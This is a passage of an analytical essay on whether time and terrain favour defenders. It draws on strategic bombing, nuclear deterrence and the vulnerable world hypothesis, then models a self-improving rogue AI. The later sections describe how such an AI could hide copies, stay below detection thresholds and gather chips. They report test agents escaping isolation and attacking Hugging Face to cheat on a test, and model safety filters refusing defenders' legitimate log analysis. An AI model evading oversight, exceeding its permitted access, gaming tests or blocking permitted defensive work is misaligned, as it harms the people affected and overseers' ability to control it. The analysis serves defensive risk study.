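Political scientists, too, often assume that attackers want conquest. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that they mostly apply the offense-defense balance to land warfare, where an attacker needs forces to seize and hold territory. They generally agree that mobility helps attackers, who have to travel, and that firepower helps defenders, who have to stop them. Critics dispute this rule even for conquest. It fails badly for destruction, because an attacker with enough long-range firepower can succeed with that alone.

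### The bombing of Germany

The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would give the attacker the advantage. He accepted that modern weapons favored the defender on the ground, but argued that aircraft could fly over the trenches and come from any direction, so a defender would need far more planes to guard every city than an attacker needed to bomb one. Douhet expected terrified civilians to force their governments to make peace, perhaps before the armies had finished mobilizing.

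The Allied bombing of Germany tested this prediction. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government study, sent teams into Germany behind the advancing armies to inspect factories and question thousands of people. It estimated that air attacks killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left about 7.5 million homeless.

German morale fell. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and according to the Survey, they would have voted themselves out of the war if they could. But they lived in a police state, and most kept working. Hamburg came closest to Douhet's prediction. In the summer of 1943, British raids destroyed about a third of the city's houses and shocked Germany more than any later raid on a city. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like these might end the war quickly.

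City raids before the autumn of 1944 also did little to reduce arms production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, machine tools often survived when buildings collapsed, and Germany had entered the war with idle capacity. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, although Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant early that year.

At first the attackers suffered losses they couldn't sustain. On 14 October 1943, the Americans sent 228 bombers beyond the range of their fighter escort to attack ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and lost 62 of them, or 27%. At that rate, a force would have only 39% of its planes left after three raids. The Americans suspended such raids, and the Germans used the next four months to repair and disperse the industry. The defenders benefited from time the attackers left unused, much as Clausewitz would have expected.

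Then the attack grew stronger, which rarely happens to an invading army. Long-range fighters began to escort the bombers and shot down experienced German pilots faster than Germany could replace them. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944.

Control of the air let the bombers return to a target as often as necessary. They attacked the synthetic oil plant at Leuna 22 times. Several thousand workers had it partly running about ten days after the first attack and kept repairing it, but it averaged only 9% of capacity until the end of the war. The German army ran short of fuel, and attacks on railways and canals then brought down the rest of the economy. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe and doubted that dispersal or underground factories could save a country whose enemy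 controlled the air.

The campaign is an imperfect example of an attack meant only to destroy, because the Allies bombed Germany partly to prepare for an invasion, and armies had to finish the war. The defenders lasted so long partly because a single bomber did limited damage. The attackers had to keep coming back, and the Germans could shoot at them each time and make repairs between raids.

### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

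Nuclear weapons took away most of that protection. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie recalled that on London's best day against German flying bombs, in August 1944, the defenders stopped 97 of 101. He remarked that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered it a good record.

Suppose a defense stops each incoming weapon with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all *n* of them is

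*s*^*n*

With *s* = 96% and 100 weapons, this chance is less than 2%. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the defense would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one. A defender can do well against ordinary bombers with a much lower success rate. If he shoots down 10% on every raid, the attacker has about a third of his planes left after ten raids.

In the 1980s the United States began a program to intercept nuclear missiles in flight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper mainly about AI and national security, notes that despite heavy investment, a defense that could stop every missile wasn't feasible. Better knowledge of the weapons doesn't help defenders much either. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), only minor protections against nuclear bombs exist, and people can develop them without detailed knowledge of how to build a bomb.

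In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained the change by distinguishing the power to hurt an enemy from the power to defeat him. Conquerors had always been able to hurt civilians, but they usually had to beat the defending army first. A missile can reach civilians while their army is still intact. Because the army can no longer protect them by keeping the enemy out, their government has to rely on threatening retaliation. Brodie had already concluded that the chief purpose of the armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

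Clausewitz's defender strikes back to defeat the invader. Nuclear deterrence keeps the counterstroke but uses the threat of it to prevent an attack. Retaliation would not bring back the dead, and having to carry it out would mean that the threat had failed.

Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain, *L* what retaliation would cost him, and *r* the chance that it follows. The threat deters him if

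*G* < *rL*

The defender will retaliate only if his weapons survive the first strike, he knows who attacked him, and he is willing to strike back. If each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, *r* is 12.5%. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, that is more than enough to deter an attack. A government that could lose its cities and its hold on power may therefore hold back even if it doubts that its enemy would retaliate.

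But if *L* is zero, the threat is useless however likely retaliation is. *L* may be zero for someone who expects to die in the attack and cares about nothing the defender could destroy. An attacker who is sure nobody will identify him can treat *r* as zero. Deterrence also can't prevent an accident, and it may fail in a false alarm, when a government believes the enemy has already attacked.

Deterrence is also fragile when a first strike could destroy the other side's weapons, because both governments then have a reason to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced this danger in the 1960s, partly by putting missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. Each side could then wait more safely. Their long standoff resembled the idle armies that Clausewitz described, but it arose because both sides knew that neither could defend its cities. Blagden argues that new ways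 of destroying an enemy's nuclear forces help explain why states still compete for power despite deterrence.

### When one person is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons require materials that are difficult to produce. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

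Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He sets the threshold for devastation far short of extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

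If *N* people have the means to cause mass destruction and a share *f* of all people would use them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose *f* is one in a million, which Bostrom thinks is plausibly too low. If a thousand people have the means, the chance is about 0.1%. If a million do, it is 63%, and with ten million it is almost 100%. Halving *f* would still leave the chance above 99% with ten million people, so Bostrom expects little from trying to change people's motives. He also considers deterrence inadequate for the most destructive technologies, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator afterward.

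*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses the same problem for a world in which many people have access to powerful AI. Where deterrence doesn't apply, defenders have to block each destructive technology directly. The paper warns that this may be hopeless if some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing with constant surveillance of everyone could give the world general protection against cheap mass destruction. Some cases would also need strong global governance, since one state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others. He acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny. These powers might also turn some harmless people into enemies of society, enlarging the group they were meant to control.

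An online essay, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection fails if one person is enough to cause one, but it is stronger when the task takes skill, helpers and years of work. The formula above assumes that people with the means are as likely as anyone else to want destruction, and they may be less likely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and sought weapons of mass destruction, yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. The objection would be weaker if such weapons became cheaper and easier to make.

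Bostrom also questions whether technology must keep developing. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it.

In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complains that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists. That reading of Bostrom is fair. He leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. However, a claim that something will happen "at some point" is very hard to refute, so the hypothesis is more useful for showing what a defense might have to withstand than for predicting that it will have to.

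### What still protects people

Defenders who can't stop an attack can still reduce the harm it does. Germany built concrete bunkers to withstand direct hits, but they had room for only about eight million people. Most of the others sheltered in their basements, where casualties were heavy. Dispersing factories kept aircraft production going but made it depend more on railways, which the Allies then bombed. Badly hit towns could call on fire brigades from neighboring towns. This help requires undamaged neighbors, so many cities would recover more slowly if they were all hit on one day than if they were hit over several years.

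Public health measures don't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. If each infected person would infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/*R*

With *R* = 3, they have to prevent just over two-thirds of infections. The outbreak will die out even if almost a third still happen, whereas a missile defense that let through a third of the warheads would be a disaster.

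*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that biology favors the attacker because a disease can multiply long before anyone develops a cure. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) argues that attackers might also use a long series of different methods. If a million attacks were possible and each defense took a year to develop, civilization would be exposed for a million years. This calculation assumes that people develop defenses one at a time and that each works against only one kind of attack. But cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks work against many diseases, including new ones. Still, the 2017 paper is right that a defense helps only if people have installed it widely and decide in time to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study finding that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, but the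 report says the balance can shift, sometimes unpredictably.

Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. Years of bombing killed fewer than one in 200 of the people in Germany. An attacker may need only one success in many attempts to devastate a country, but he has to succeed everywhere to leave no survivors. Suppose twenty isolated communities each have a 10% chance of surviving after a catastrophe. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives. If a single cause, such as worldwide crop failure, would kill either all of them or none, the chance that any survive is only 10%.

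An attacker who wants no survivors also faces many of the burdens of conquest that destruction alone would avoid. He has to search islands, mountains and shelters, and stay supplied throughout, perhaps for years. The survivors would gain nothing by surrendering, so they would have every reason to hide or fight. He avoids these burdens only if the means of killing reaches everyone without further effort from him. Even if a small group survived, it might fail to rebuild, and its survival would not help the billions who had died.

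The table assumes an attacker who wants only destruction and can do most of it in a few blows.

| Clausewitz's premise | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unused time benefits the defender | Survives | Nobody is harmed until the attacker acts, though he may use the time to prepare |
| Keeping is easier than gaining | Often fails | The attacker doesn't have to gain or hold anything, and many things are easier to destroy than to protect |
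| Ground and prepared positions help the defender | Weakens | Shelters and dispersal reduce the harm, but the attacker may not have to cross any ground |
| Surprise seldom decides a war | Weakens | One successful surprise may do all the damage the attacker wants |
| The attacker weakens as he advances | Mostly fails | He has nothing to garrison or blockade, but he can still wear himself out if he has to return many times |
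| The people strengthen the defense | Weakens | They can't ambush a missile, but they can help with warning, rescue, public health and repair |
| Allies help the defender | Weakens | They can add to the threat of retaliation and help rebuild, but they may be too late to stop the attack |
| The defender can strike back | Weakens | The threat can deter a known attacker with something to lose, but the blow can't undo the destruction |

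## Whether time favors defenders against a self-improving rogue AI

An attacker who wants only destruction can use a delay to prepare. A rogue AI, one that acts against everyone else and under no one's control, could also use it to grow by copying itself onto more computers or improving its own software. Its defenders would be growing too, because they use AI as well. As in Wellington's campaign, waiting helps them only while the ratio of their strength to the attacker's is rising.

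### How long a small rogue needs to catch up

Suppose a rogue starts with a share *s* of the defenders' capability. Its capability doubles every *T*ᵣ months and theirs every *T*_d months. If the rogue doubles faster, it reaches parity after

*t* = log₂(1/*s*) / (1/*T*ᵣ − 1/*T*_d)

months. For a rogue that starts at 1%, this gives:

| Rogue doubles every | Defenders double every | Parity after |
|---|---|---|
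| 4 months | 8 months | 53 months |
| 2 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 27 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | Never |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI would grow. The time the rogue needs depends more on the difference between the two growth rates than on the starting gap. In the first case, a rogue that started at 0.1% would need only 27 months longer. With the original starting gap, if the defenders doubled every five months instead of every eight, the rogue would need 133 months instead of 53.

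The formula assumes that both sides grow at constant rates for years and that nobody shuts down any of the rogue's copies. It also reduces each side's strength to one number, although a few excellent systems are hard to compare with a million mediocre ones. Finally, it treats parity as the moment of danger, but a rogue that could do all the damage it wanted with a tenth of the defenders' capability would be ready after 27 months in the first case, half the time it needs for parity.

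### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long people take to do them. On its original chart, this length doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the update, but takes the figure from another news report.

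Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, based on data that OpenAI and Google reported about their own use of AI. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted.

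Neither trend measures how fast a rogue AI would improve. Both describe models that companies built with their own chips and staff, so they are at least as good a guide to how fast defenders could improve. Being able to complete tasks twice as long also doesn't make a side twice as strong in a conflict.

Developers also report that AI does more and more of the work of building AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress.

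METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, addresses the second question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR saw nothing likely to stop this progress within a year, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

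This is better evidence than the companies' own claims, but it isn't fully independent. Anthropic supplied the data and, before publication, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but one company's partly censored results are weak support for that estimate.

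### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In their September paper, the condition for this is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, *e* is the gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI, and *c* is the gain in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms. They estimate *r* at about 1, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. So *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra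 point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains. They would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach 15% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a July note (METR, 2026), two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's November study doesn't settle the question, since AI could double the pace of research once without making it speed up indefinitely.

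Self-improvement may also slow as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. In one METR test, six models tried to speed up a training program that people had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that the models could spend up to $10,000 but made only small improvements.

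Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic. His reproduction number is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

where *a* is how much a better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that makes it into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. The time it takes to build the next model limits how quickly this happens. With *R* = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can double no faster than about every ten months.

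Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can pass this threshold together, even if none of them would pass it alone, as long as they use each other's improvements. That should help defenders, who can share their work, more than a rogue that has to do its own research. But a rogue could use whatever the defenders publish.

### Who has the strongest models

A rogue might not need to do any research if it can run open models, which anyone can download. Each time a developer releases a better one, the rogue can switch to it. If the best models double in capability every *T* months and the rogue's are *L* months behind, each of its models has

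2^(−*L*/*T*)

of the capability of the best.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the gap at about a year. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag leaves the rogue's models at 59% of the best, and a twelve-month lag leaves them at 12.5%. The rogue is still much weaker overall if the defenders can run thousands of times as many copies.

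Such comparisons can include only the closed models that outsiders have been able to test. Zvi points out that developers also have stronger, unreleased models. These extend defenders' lead if developers use them for defense, for example to find and fix software weaknesses before others can exploit them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that the effect of an advance depends partly on who has access to it and at what cost.

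But if the rogue is an escaped, unreleased model, it may be more capable than anything most defenders have. Its starting share of 1% would then reflect only its lack of machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

### How delay could help the rogue

In Burtsev's model, self-improvement can pass the threshold before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary progress, which is one reason to fear delay. The problem is worse with a hidden rogue AI, because defenders can't see its results at all. If they shut down only the copies they can find, the copies that hide best will remain.

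A rogue AI could also use the time to gather money and machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares it to North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The paper adds that an AI could pursue plans for far longer than a human lifetime. An AI that can wait for decades lacks an attacker's usual reason to hurry, though it would have to stay hidden and keep its computers running while it waited.

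Meanwhile, Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people could become dependent on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Suppose AI systems provide 90% of the defenders' capability, and the defenders have to switch them off because they suspect the rogue has got into them. A rogue that had 1% of the defenders' capability would then have 10% of what remains. If the rogue's capability doubles every four months and the defenders' every eight, that saves the rogue 27 months of catching up.

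### How delay could help the defenders

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that positive feedback doesn't have to lead to runaway growth, because a shortage of chips, energy, data or time for experiments can slow it down. Defenders own nearly all of these resources. They can also use a delay to fix their software and improve detection, and the rogue has to replace each machine they recover.

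Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show how these losses could wear down a small rogue. They model a population of *N* AI agents that repeatedly try to take over enough computing power to run more agents. In each round the population grows by the fraction

*κp*(*N*) − *μ*

where *p*(*N*) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of new agents per existing agent if it does, and *μ* is the share of agents lost. The population shrinks whenever *p* is below *μ*/*κ*. If agents work together, *p* rises with *N*, so there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows.

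For example, suppose each success adds one new agent for every two existing ones, and defenders remove 10% of the agents each round. The rogue then needs a 20% success rate to offset its losses. If 100 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the chance of failure falls by about 7% each time the population doubles, the rogue reaches that rate at a critical size of about 325 agents. If defenders remove 15% each round, the rogue needs a 30% success rate, and the critical size rises to about 1,235. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore allow defenders to defeat a rogue several times larger.

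Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim it predicts real numbers. They assume that machines never become scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and both assumptions probably favor the rogue. But the threshold means that testing a few agents can't show what thousands would do together, so they recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions.

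### Chips, power and money

A rogue AI needs chips to run on, electricity to power them and money to pay for both. Other people own almost all of this. Like an army living off a hostile country, the AI has to take what it needs, and the more it takes, the easier it is to notice.

Training the most advanced models would be very hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer would need about 9 gigawatts by 2030 if growth continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Developers have already split training between sites, so a rogue AI might not need a single huge building, but it would still need the power. Stolen money would buy only a limited amount of computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers.

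The need for chips can limit a rogue AI's growth. Suppose a rogue can use up to 0.1% of the world's AI chips without being noticed, and starts with a hundredth of that. Its holdings double every two months, while the world's stock doubles every seven months, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rogue reaches the limit after about 19 months. From then on, its holdings can grow only as fast as the world's stock unless it takes chips openly, which would show defenders where to strike.

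The rogue AI could still try to use its chips more efficiently. With only a thousandth of the world's chips, it would need algorithms about a thousand times as efficient as the defenders' to match them. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, this would take more than six years, even if the defenders made no progress.

A rogue with few chips would probably improve more slowly than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the algorithms used in the first stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but 1.5 times at small scale. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A rogue can copy itself with enough chips to run the copies, but to improve itself it probably has to run many experiments that fail.

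Limiting a rogue AI's growth doesn't necessarily limit the harm it can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that more dangerous plans need more computing power, so the danger grows with the amount a rogue controls. But *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined several kinds of AI-assisted attack and found that a cluster of older chips costing a few thousand dollars would be enough for any of them. Cutting off a rogue's supply of chips works better against plans to dominate the defenders than against attacks that need only a handful of machines.

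### When to wait

Before a rogue AI exists, delay favors the defenders if they use it to repair weak systems and prepare to detect intrusions, much as Wellington used the winter of 1809 to build his defensive lines. If developers spend that time building stronger models that nobody can control, the delay adds to the danger.

Once a rogue AI has escaped and is growing undetected, time probably favors it, at least until it has taken all the resources it can without being noticed. If it can do irreparable damage before then, it doesn't help the defenders that it would eventually have run out of chips. They also can't calculate the force ratio, because they don't know how strong the AI is. The number of copies they can see may be falling while the total number rises.

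Defenders who have found part of a rogue AI may still have a reason to wait briefly before striking. Suppose the rogue has 1,000 agents, doubles every two months, and dies out if it falls below a critical size of 325. The defenders have located 60% of the agents. If they strike now, 400 survive and the rogue can grow again. If they search for another month, the rogue will have about 1,414 agents, but the defenders may have located 95% of them. A strike would then leave only about 71, too few to recover. If the defenders have still located only 60%, about 566 would survive, and striking at once would have been better.

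## Which other premises hold for many AI-assisted defenders

Even when delay doesn't help the defenders, they may have the other advantages Clausewitz listed: terrain, popular support, allies and the ability to counterattack. Some technologists expect advantages like these to protect the world from a rogue AI, because they think most AI systems will be working for the defenders.

In a public exchange with other researchers in 2019, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that if someone built a dangerous machine, others could build a second one solely to disable it. He expected the specialized machine to win if both had equal computing power, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. But a rogue could also build specialized machines to disable the defenders.

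In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without helping anyone dominate them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because the attacker has astonishing new technology while the defenders barely improve. If AI can design such weapons, he argues, people can also use it to build better air filters, disease detection and computer security. His argument requires that many people have AI that isn't far behind the best, and he would still prefer slower AI progress.

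### Ground the defenders own

The defenders' own computers and software are the counterpart of ground. Defenders know how their systems normally run, can watch for anything unusual, and can rebuild a machine that an intruder has damaged. The intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network and may leave traces at each step. But because many organizations run the same programs, the intruder can practice on an exact copy at home, an advantage no general had.

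The shipping company Maersk owned its ground, in this case its computers and network, which helped it recover after malware called NotPetya crippled its computers worldwide in June 2017. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It was also lucky, because the only surviving copy of a crucial directory was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the flaws NotPetya exploited, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

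Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that such delays are normal outside the best-run technology companies. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such firms have survived partly because there weren't enough skilled criminals to attack them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making attacks cheap. They don't test this experimentally, and the survey may overstate the delays, since a firm without a policy may still update automatically. But their point about skilled labor is a good one, because many defenders have relied more on the shortage of skilled attackers than on their own security.

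More effort doesn't always help the defender, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and each side has a chance *q* of finding any given one. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is

1 − [1 − *q*(1 − *q*)]^20

This is 18% when *q* is 1%, almost 100% when *q* is 50%, and 18% again when *q* is 99%. So better tools on both sides help the attacker at first, and help the defender only once he can find nearly everything.

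The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, gives some idea of what AI-assisted defenders could do by August 2025. In the final, seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source software for 70 flaws the organizers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. The best single team found 43 flaws, so defenders gained by pooling their results.

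By the formula, an attacker with equally good tools would still be almost certain to find an opening at these rates. That is probably too pessimistic, because such an attacker will tend to find the same flaws as the defenders, who will have fixed many of them. On the other hand, the teams only had to write patches, without having to persuade thousands of companies to install them.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defense directly in 23 contests between AI teams. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only the target's network address. Each contest lasted 15 minutes. With two teams per contest, there were 46 attempts at each task:

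| Result | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders did significantly better than attackers only when the defenders were free to break their own services. They found no significant difference on the two stricter measures, though 46 attempts are too few to show that the sides were equal. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool they tested.

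Attackers failed to break in almost 72% of the time. Clausewitz would have credited the defender for every failure, but that measure overstates the strength of defense, because some attackers might have succeeded with another hour. An organization still has the advantage of ground if it can repair its systems without shutting them down, but many can't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had to defend itself against AI agents that nobody had told to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages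 anyway. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on their test.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected several signals and flagged it. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It closed the flaws, canceled the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and called in the police and outside specialists. The intruding agents had been inside for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it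 could have responded faster.

OpenAI had much earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this activity was. They rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, and within days the agents were using it again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

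OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were responsible.

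The case supports Clausewitz's view that a defender has an advantage on familiar ground. It is weaker evidence that defenders could contain a determined rogue agent, because these agents were trying to get a better test result, not to destroy anything or survive. Wijk and colleagues also found that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running around 12 July for unknown reasons, so Hugging Face may have faced a weaker attack at the end.

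Later events suggest that responding can be harder than detecting. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The state also alleges that in September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these claims.

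### People who report, refuse and disconnect

Employees, banks and cloud companies could help defenders against a rogue AI, as local inhabitants help the defender in Clausewitz's argument. They can report odd behavior, refuse to rent servers to the AI or move its money, and disconnect machines it has entered.

One engineer's report stopped a serious attack in March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program used on many servers. An unknown person had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer to plant it. Freund reported it before the altered version reached most servers. But the maintainer had unknowingly helped the attacker, and a rogue AI could also deceive people into helping it, or pay them.

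A report also has to reach someone who understands it and can act, which didn't happen at OpenAI in May.

Refusals can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents faced no such filters. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders fuller access, but defenders need that access before an attack.

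Disconnecting is the surest response but also the most disruptive. In May 2021 criminals locked some of the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of fuel during the days it was closed. Managers who expect such disruption will hesitate to disconnect, especially if they aren't sure that a rogue is present. Popular support is therefore more dependable for warning of an attack than for stopping one.

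### Allies and the weakest link

A rogue AI that threatens everyone gives almost every state and firm a reason to help its victims, more than Napoleon did. They may still leave the burden to others, as Napoleon's enemies often did. How much their help matters depends on the task.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished protection that depends on the best single effort from protection that depends on the worst. If one laboratory finds a software flaw and publishes a fix, everyone can use it, even if the other laboratories did nothing. But when each landowner on an island builds his own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in where the wall is lowest.

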